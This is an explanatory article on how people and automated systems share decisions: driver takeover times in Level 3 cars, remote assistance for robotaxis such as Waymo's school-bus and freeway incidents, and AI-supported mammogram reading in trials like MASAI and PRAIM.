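Ten seconds is long compared with most takeover times measured in the laboratory. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device, and less time if the situation was urgent. But many of these experiments put an obstacle a few seconds ahead, so drivers had to take over quickly.

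*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 people took over at 113 kilometres an hour, sometimes after reading and sometimes after watching the road. They typically took about six seconds after reading and four and a half after watching, but individual times ranged from roughly 2 to 26 seconds. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of these drivers but far too short for the slowest.

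A driver can take control quickly but badly. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. Researchers therefore measure the quality of takeovers as well as their speed, for example by recording how sharply people brake or swerve and whether they check their mirrors before changing lanes.

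*Takeover times in highly automated driving* (2016), a simulator study from the German insurers' accident research unit, timed the steps separately for distracted drivers. It reported how long 90% of them took to reach each one:

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---:|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
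| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

A driver can thus take control several seconds before she knows how fast she is going or what is behind her. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 250 metres between when she switches off the automation at 8 seconds and when she checks the mirror at 15. Taking over also cancels the car's fallback while she is still working out what is going on. If she had left the wheel alone, the car would have begun to stop at 10 seconds or soon after.

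The UN regulation partly addresses this. During a takeover request, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. This is a much better test than grip alone, but it can't establish that she has understood the scene. The Philadelphia crash also shows that a camera can register a driver as watching the road when she is looking at a phone.

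Simulator results may also be too optimistic. Volunteers know that a request to take over is coming, and they have usually let the car drive for minutes rather than for weeks of uneventful commuting. But they face no real danger, so some may respond more slowly than they would on a motorway.

### Level 3 in late 2026

Few drivers have had to answer such a request in their own car. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed there to 95 kilometres an hour. In the United States, it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for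 fleets on designated roads, with speed limits of 50 and 80 kilometres an hour.

Most of the next systems are not expected soon. In addition to Volkswagen's and General Motors' plans, Ford intends to offer its first eyes-off system in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

Carmakers are expanding supervised driving much faster. Ashby (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that Mercedes is introducing hands-free motorway assistance in Germany at the end of 2026, at speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. The system can start overtaking without the driver's approval, but she must always be ready to take over. It can drive 35 kilometres an hour faster than Drive Pilot could, but it doesn't guarantee her notice before she has to take control. Supervised driving is easier for Mercedes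 to offer because the driver remains responsible for noticing what the car misses.

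## Answering a driverless car's questions from a control room

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software can't interpret a scene, so the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who may be in another state or country. Much of what the public knows about this work concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### From question to answer

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a lorry standing in its lane. The lorry may be waiting for a traffic light or unloading furniture, and the software can't determine which. The car stops behind it and sends a question and live video to the control room. A human agent watches the video and answers the question, or suggests a path around the lorry. The software compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors detect, then follows or rejects it.

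The software keeps analysing the scene while it waits. Waymo has said that the car resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News. If the lorry drives off, for example, the car no longer needs an answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond only to requests from the software and don't continuously watch the cars. This is a form of deferral, so the agents can't correct the software when it is confident but wrong.

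Waymo says the typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With the longer delay, sending a picture and getting an answer back takes half a second, and the agent probably needs much longer than that to look and decide. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. When the car is stopped, the transmission delay is less dangerous than a change in the scene after the agent has looked. A pedestrian may step out while the agent is answering, so the software has to check again before the car moves.

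Agents also help after crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reported.

### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its findings the next month in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven companies disclosed how often people help their cars. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. Waymo did say that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of help requests per mile.

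A falling rate of questions is welcome if the software has become better at understanding scenes. But a company could lower the rate by having its software ask only when it is extremely uncertain, which would leave more mistakes uncorrected. To judge the arrangement, an outsider would need to know how often the software asks, how often the agents are wrong, and how often the software rejects their advice.

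The companies were more open about delays. The table gives the figures in the Senate office's report, with a dash where it has none.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | – |
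| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. The distinction matters because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously, while a remote assistant usually answers a question about a car that has stopped or slowed down.

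Delay is therefore a more serious concern for Tesla, which lets its remote workers drive the cars and has given no figures for its delay. TechSpot reported that the workers can take control only when a car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. At that speed, a car with a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction would travel about 2.7 metres between filming a hazard and receiving the command to brake. TechYes reported that Tesla described direct control as a "last resort". Waymo's American crash-response team can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says its staff do not drive the cars.

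About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office criticised this because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it checks all its agents' driving records and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. A licence is a rough measure of competence for this job anyway, since an American agent may have passed a driving test in Michigan years ago and now have to apply Texas law. Testing agents on the questions the cars send would probably be a better measure.

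All seven companies said their software could drive safely without remote help and would ignore dangerous advice. Some also said a car unable to reach an agent in time would often move to a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. Markey's office took this as evidence that the cars depend on people. Both can be true, because a car that safely pulls over and waits has avoided a crash but hasn't completed the trip.

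The newsletter Changing Lanes objected that remote assistance was neither new nor a scandal. That is a fair reply to anyone surprised that driverless cars get human help, but it doesn't settle whether the help is good enough. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was drafting a law to set standards for agents' location, qualifications and connection delays, and to require reporting.

### The school bus in Austin

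At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two side stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. Texas law requires drivers in this situation to stop and stay stopped.

According to NTSB's preliminary report, which draws on video, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, travelling in the same direction. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

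Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations are less likely because the agent worked in the United States, where Waymo's agents have American licences and its connection is faster. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems too short to make someone miss signals that stayed on until after the answer. The NTSB has not yet explained what the agent saw on the screen or why the answer was wrong.

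NTSB has established only that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved. It is still determining the probable cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the finding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

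### The dispute with the school district

Waymo and the Austin school district had been in dispute since the previous autumn over a fault that involved no remote agent. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. The software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off while the bus was still loading. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

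Waymo updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. But an NHTSA official noted in an email to Waymo that the district had listed 19 illegal passes and asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district said at least five of the violations came after Waymo had told it about a fix. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, since the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

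The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to suspend its service around schools, TechYes reported. A suspension would have meant fewer rides for Waymo and some inconvenience for its passengers, while continuing the service left schoolchildren exposed to a fault that the district could not check for itself. In December, Waymo filed a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

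Two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, the district reported that a Waymo had passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later added another illegal pass, on March 25, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the safety recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

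The update may have reduced the problem despite NHTSA's finding. The original fault lasted only about two months, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents over a longer period. Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause, such as an agent giving a wrong answer, which a change to how the software treats a waiting bus can't prevent. NHTSA intends to identify what caused them.

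Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is encouraging, but citations don't capture every violation. The first incident that Waymo linked to the original fault led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

### When one answer can cancel caution

The car had already stopped, as the law required, when the agent in Michigan mistakenly answered "No." But it was Waymo that had decided one answer was enough to set the car moving again.

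The companies' promise that their cars will reject dangerous advice offers little protection here. Software can reject a suggested path through a parked van because its sensors detect the van, but it is much less able to reject an answer about something it was uncertain about. Waymo's software sent a question about the signals because it had not resolved that question itself.

The software could still treat the answer as evidence rather than a final ruling. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that a bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it lowers the odds that they are on from 9:1 to 9:49, which is still a chance of about 16%. If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless that chance is below 1%.

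If a second agent independently answered "No", the chance that the signals were on would fall to about 0.4%, and the car could go. But if both agents were looking at the same blurred video, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the real chance would be higher. All these numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not reported what probability Waymo's software assigned to the signals being on.

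Waymo could also use a version of the "either" rule, under which the car stays stopped if either the software or the agent detects active signals. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, for instance behind a yellow van that the software had mistaken for a school bus. To limit the wait, the car could send the disagreement to another agent to settle. Avoiding a mistake around children is worth annoying other drivers for a few more seconds.

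The wording of the question may have mattered too. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking them separately would show which part the agent disputed and let the software compare each answer with its own estimate. Agents also need a way to say that they can't tell.

In Waymo's defence, five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, at least four of them without prompting from a Waymo. Waymo's safety board also considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to the overall risk, but it doesn't justify moving a car that had already stopped correctly. Waymo can also fix a weakness in its procedure across thousands of cars, which nobody can do for human drivers.

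Removing the agents might make matters worse, since they may have correctly kept many other cars waiting behind school buses. No one outside Waymo can judge this unless the company publishes its records of agents' answers, including the correct ones.

### Too many questions at once

A control room can also fail by giving correct answers too late. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, the company said a surge in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

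The number of agents a fleet keeps busy is

agents = cars × questions per car per hour × seconds per answer / 3,600.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty at any given time. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car asks two questions an hour, the agents receive 6,000 questions an hour, enough to keep 50 of them busy. At three questions per car, they receive 9,000, which would take 75 agents. The 70 on duty can answer only 8,400, so the queue grows by 600 questions an hour.

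After one hour of this, a new question would wait more than four minutes for an answer, and after two hours, more than eight. If demand then fell back to two questions per car, the agents could answer 2,400 more questions an hour than arrived and would clear the backlog in half an hour. A modest rise in demand can therefore lengthen response times from seconds to minutes.

The companies don't disclose request rates, and the 30 seconds per question is also an assumption, so this calculation can't show how close Waymo is to its limit. Waymo's 70 agents include the crash-response team, which may leave fewer people for routine questions. The fleet has also grown to about 4,500 cars, which would need 75 agents at two questions per car an hour, although Waymo may have hired more since February.

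Staffing for an average day is risky because a power cut affects many cars at once. When one car stops to wait for an agent, other drivers can usually go around it, but dozens of waiting cars can block a district. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Agents may then have to free particular cars before others can move, which is hard if the system treats each car's question separately.

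A company could keep more agents on standby, though they would often have little to do. It could also apply a single answer about a junction to every car waiting there, since they may all have sent the same question. That would greatly shorten the queue, but one wrong answer could send several cars into the junction. Programming the cars to follow the four-way-stop rule without asking would remove the queue. This makes sense if the software is reliable at dark signals, but agents would no longer have a chance to catch its errors.

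### People on the road who must be obeyed

Waymo's software can reject a remote agent's advice, but a driverless car has to obey a police officer directing traffic. Officers sometimes override the ordinary rules, such as by telling drivers to go through a red light. Construction crews also change the rules when they close a lane with cones.

Police on California's freeways use a manoeuvre called a traffic break, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back traffic so crews can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Drivers see no sign to stay behind it, but most work out that they should. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break and briefly drove onto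 the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

A day earlier, three Waymo cars had entered lanes closed for construction on US 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It pointed out that no collisions or injuries had occurred in the construction zone.

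The ban followed months of similar incidents and attempts to fix them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving, with updated software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents |
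| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter the closure on US 101 |
| November 11 | California's ban takes effect |

Remote assistance was of limited use in these cases because the software has to recognise a problem before it can request help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in May the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Speed is another obstacle because a car at 65 miles an hour covers almost 900 metres while an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, and stopping in a freeway lane to wait is dangerous.

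Waymo's summer safety recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The company changed the software and let its agents do more to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. That could get the car out sooner, but the workers would already have been in danger. Wilkins (2026) noted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars still entered the US 101 closure three days after Waymo's November 6 update.

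On November 19, Waymo filed two more safety recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported that by the end of the month Waymo still had no final fix for closed freeway lanes and was relying on keeping its cars off freeways. California says its ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver told to wait would normally keep waiting if a lorry blocked her view of the officer, but software that responds only to what its cameras currently show could treat the instruction as having ended. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, before it filed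 the recall.

Hogan raises a harder case, in which someone other than a police officer waves a car through a red light. Obeying everyone would make the car easy to misdirect, but waiting for proof of authority may leave it blocking a junction during an emergency. Waymo could reasonably treat a signal to stop differently from a signal to go through a red light. At low speed, stopping for a stranger usually does little harm. Before obeying a stranger who waves it through a red light, the car needs to establish who is giving the instruction and whether the way is clear. A remote agent could help with both if the car can safely wait for an answer.

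## Adding AI to the reading of mammograms

A screening programme can later check whether many of its decisions were right, because a missed cancer is often diagnosed within a few years. Researchers have therefore been able to test several ways of sharing the decision between radiologists and AI. Most of these methods start from European double reading, where a panel of radiologists decides the doubtful cases, and differ in the step at which they use AI.

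| Procedure | What happens to each mammogram |
|---|---|
| AI chooses between one and two readers | The AI scores the image. One radiologist reads it if the score is low or middling, and two read it if the score is high. A reader can clear the woman, recall her or ask a panel to decide. |
| AI replaces one reader | One radiologist and the AI assess the image separately. If both clear it, the woman gets an all-clear. If either flags it, a panel decides. |
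| AI is a third reader | Two radiologists and the AI assess the image separately. If all three clear it, the woman gets an all-clear. If any of them flags it, a panel decides. |
| AI warns only when it contradicts a "normal" reading | A radiologist reads the image. If she calls it normal but the AI's score is very high, a warning shows her the suspicious area and she decides again. A second radiologist also reads the image, and a panel decides if either of them flags it. |

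When the AI replaces a reader or acts as a third one, its flag alone sends the case to a panel. In the other two procedures, its flag leads to further action only if a radiologist is also suspicious.

### One reader or two

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading, in which AI determined the number of readers.

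An AI system called Transpara scored each image in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, they could also display marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the image without them.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Because cancer is rare among low-scoring images, a radiologist should be slower to recall a woman over a faint shadow in one of them, and quicker if the image has a score of 10. The risk is that a wrong score will mislead the radiologist.

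Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the scores separated high and low risk well. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the women with a score of 10. They found it in only six of the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so a second reader would have had very little to find in that group.

The table shows the results for the whole trial. The interval cancer rates come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

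| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases sent to a panel | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, including those by panels, and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The researchers didn't measure how much time this saved.

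The radiologists' judgement still had a large effect on who was recalled. The researchers told them to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that were made, though a few of the additional women may have had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed.

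### Why an upper limit of 1.18 was good enough

A procedure that finds more cancers at screening might still miss dangerous ones, so MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by less than a margin that researchers set in advance. The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the AI procedure would pass if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the procedure passed narrowly.

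This doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval doesn't lie entirely below 1.00. The best single estimate is a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two procedures were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both presented the 12% reduction as a finding despite this uncertainty.

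The choice of margin depends on priorities as well as statistics. Lång and colleagues say they considered both interval cancers and reading workload when they set it. At the rate in the double-reading group, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women screened. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept that risk, but one that would accept an increase of no more than 15% would have to call the same result inconclusive.

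The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive ones, compared with 89 under double reading, and 38 larger than two centimetres, compared with 48. These differences are encouraging, but they are based on small numbers, and the trial wasn't designed to test them.

### When the AI contradicts a radiologist

MASAI compared two whole procedures, so its results reveal little about individual disagreements. Germany's PRAIM study recorded these in detail. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of their two radiologists used the AI software.

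The software, Vara, tagged more than half of the images as normal before anyone read them. It also tagged about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed a warning only if the radiologist called the image normal. The warning marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

In the AI group, 3,959 images triggered the warning, but it appeared for only 2,233 because the radiologist using the software had already flagged the others. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the warnings they saw. They also sent 8,032 cases to a panel even though the AI had tagged the images as normal.

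| | AI warned after a "normal" reading | Radiologists suspected an AI-"normal" image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases considered further | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

The warnings led to the discovery of cancer far more often than the radiologists' suspicions about images the AI had classified as normal. But those suspicions still led to the discovery of 20 cancers, along with 1,885 false alarms, or about 94 for each cancer. Letting the AI clear those images automatically would therefore make sense only to someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Most of these recalls were fairly mild, since only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy.

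Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the warnings. That may be slightly too strong, because the second radiologist might have flagged some of them independently. No one knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings pointed to real cancers, and only two or three years of follow-up can show this. If many did, radiologists should have trusted the software more.

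### A bias from choosing when to use AI

PRAIM also compared women screened with and without AI, but this comparison is harder to trust because the radiologists chose when to use the software. They could see the "normal" tags in their work list, and some read the tagged images in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the AI software lacked for part of the study, but it left the AI group with more of the easy, healthy cases.

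A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and the AI has no effect on what radiologists find. It tags 60,000 women's mammograms as normal, none of which shows cancer, and the other 40,000 include 600 cancers. Radiologists use the AI software for 40,000 of the tagged mammograms and 20,000 of the others. The AI group then has 300 cancers among 60,000 women, or 5 per 1,000, while the comparison group has 300 among 40,000, or 7.5 per 1,000. The AI appears to lower the detection rate by a third, even though it had no effect on detection.

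To make the two groups more comparable, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each image was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to images that could easily have gone into either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
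| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. Several other methods gave similar results, so the correction is probably sound. But it can't adjust for reasons that nobody recorded, whereas random assignment protects MASAI from those too. PRAIM is better evidence of what happened when radiologists and AI disagreed than of how much AI improves screening.

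### How panels treat a flag from AI alone

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI. In a paired design, two radiologists and the AI assessed the same women. A panel considered every case that any of them flagged, so the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

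Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital has used one radiologist with AI to read mammograms since June 2023, and that Lunit, the software's developer, helped pay for the study.

The panels did not treat all flags alike. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of women they recalled, depending on who had flagged the image:

| Flagged by | Women recalled |
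|---|---:|
| AI alone | 4.6% |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% |

Panels were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. For every 1,000 AI-only flags, the panels recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers, compared with 142 women and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist.

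The high success rate applies only to the AI flags the panels accepted, so it does not show that they should have trusted the AI more. A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will usually be right about them, whether or not there are cancers among the cases it dismisses. To judge the panels, researchers need to know what happened to the women who were not recalled.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used mammograms of about 46,000 women from two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up, and replaced the original second reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in the clinic, although their decisions did not affect the women's care.

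Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% with two human readers, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared. The arbitrators overruled correct AI flags for 93 women. Thirteen of their cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared before the next screening and 52 were found at that screening.

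The arbitrators had some good reasons to doubt the AI. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of those women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, and had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. Arbitration also spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a needless recall, so telling panels to accept more AI flags would be a crude solution. Better evidence about why the AI flagged an image, and more accurate marks, might help panels recall some of the 93 without recalling thousands more women.

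### AI as a third reader

Keeping both radiologists and adding AI should find the most cancers, but it also creates the most work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach with 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Any image that Transpara scored 10 went to a panel, even if both radiologists had cleared it. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists.

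| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI (estimated) | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found | 105 | about 110 | 115 |
| Cases sent to a panel | 1,403 | 1,848 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 704 | 838 |

The third reader found 10 more cancers, but panels had to consider 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women, about 15 for each extra cancer. The count of 115 cancers also leaves out any that nobody found, because the study did not follow the women long enough to detect interval cancers.

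Nine of the 10 extra cancers were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI scored 13 other cancers below 10, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, and radiologists caught them all. Four cases are too few to show that AI is bad at finding aggressive tumours, and MASAI found more triple-negative cancers in its AI group than in its control group, 16 compared with 6. The four cases still show why a programme should check which cancers it would miss before removing a reader.

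A programme can also run the AI after the radiologists have finished, to check the women they decided not to recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this approach in Aberdeen. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the radiologists had not recalled. Further review led to 55 recalls, which found 11 cancers. In four of the 11 cases, a panel had already decided not to recall the woman, so the AI's flag led people to change their minds.

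The Aberdeen reviewers looked at about 122 flagged images for each cancer they found, whereas PRAIM's radiologists saw about 11 warnings per cancer. The difference is partly because PRAIM set a much higher threshold for a warning, and partly because two radiologists in Aberdeen had already found the cancers that were easier to detect. Still, 63% of the Aberdeen reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

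### More work for the panels

AI can halve the number of ordinary readings and still overload the arbitration panels that settle disagreements, if it flags more healthy women than a second radiologist would. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 275,900 past examinations from Britain and Hungary. At the British centres, the AI wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, while the first human readers wrongly flagged 3% to 5%. Across the whole study, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

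The increase also depends on which cases a centre already sends to arbitration. Warren and colleagues found this at the two London centres:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centre that arbitrates only disagreements | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

AI still saved work overall. At the first centre, it replaced 23,019 human readings and added 1,267 arbitrations. An arbitration would have to take about 18 times as long as an ordinary reading to cancel out the saving. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time across both centres would fall by about 40%.

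But time saved on ordinary readings doesn't necessarily free up time for arbitration, which different staff may do. If the first centre screened 1,000 women a week, its arbitrators would have to review about 94 cases a week instead of about 39. Unless the centre trained more arbitrators, women would wait longer for results, or the panels would have to hurry. A hurried panel might more readily dismiss cases that only the AI flagged, which would waste much of the benefit of using it as a reader.

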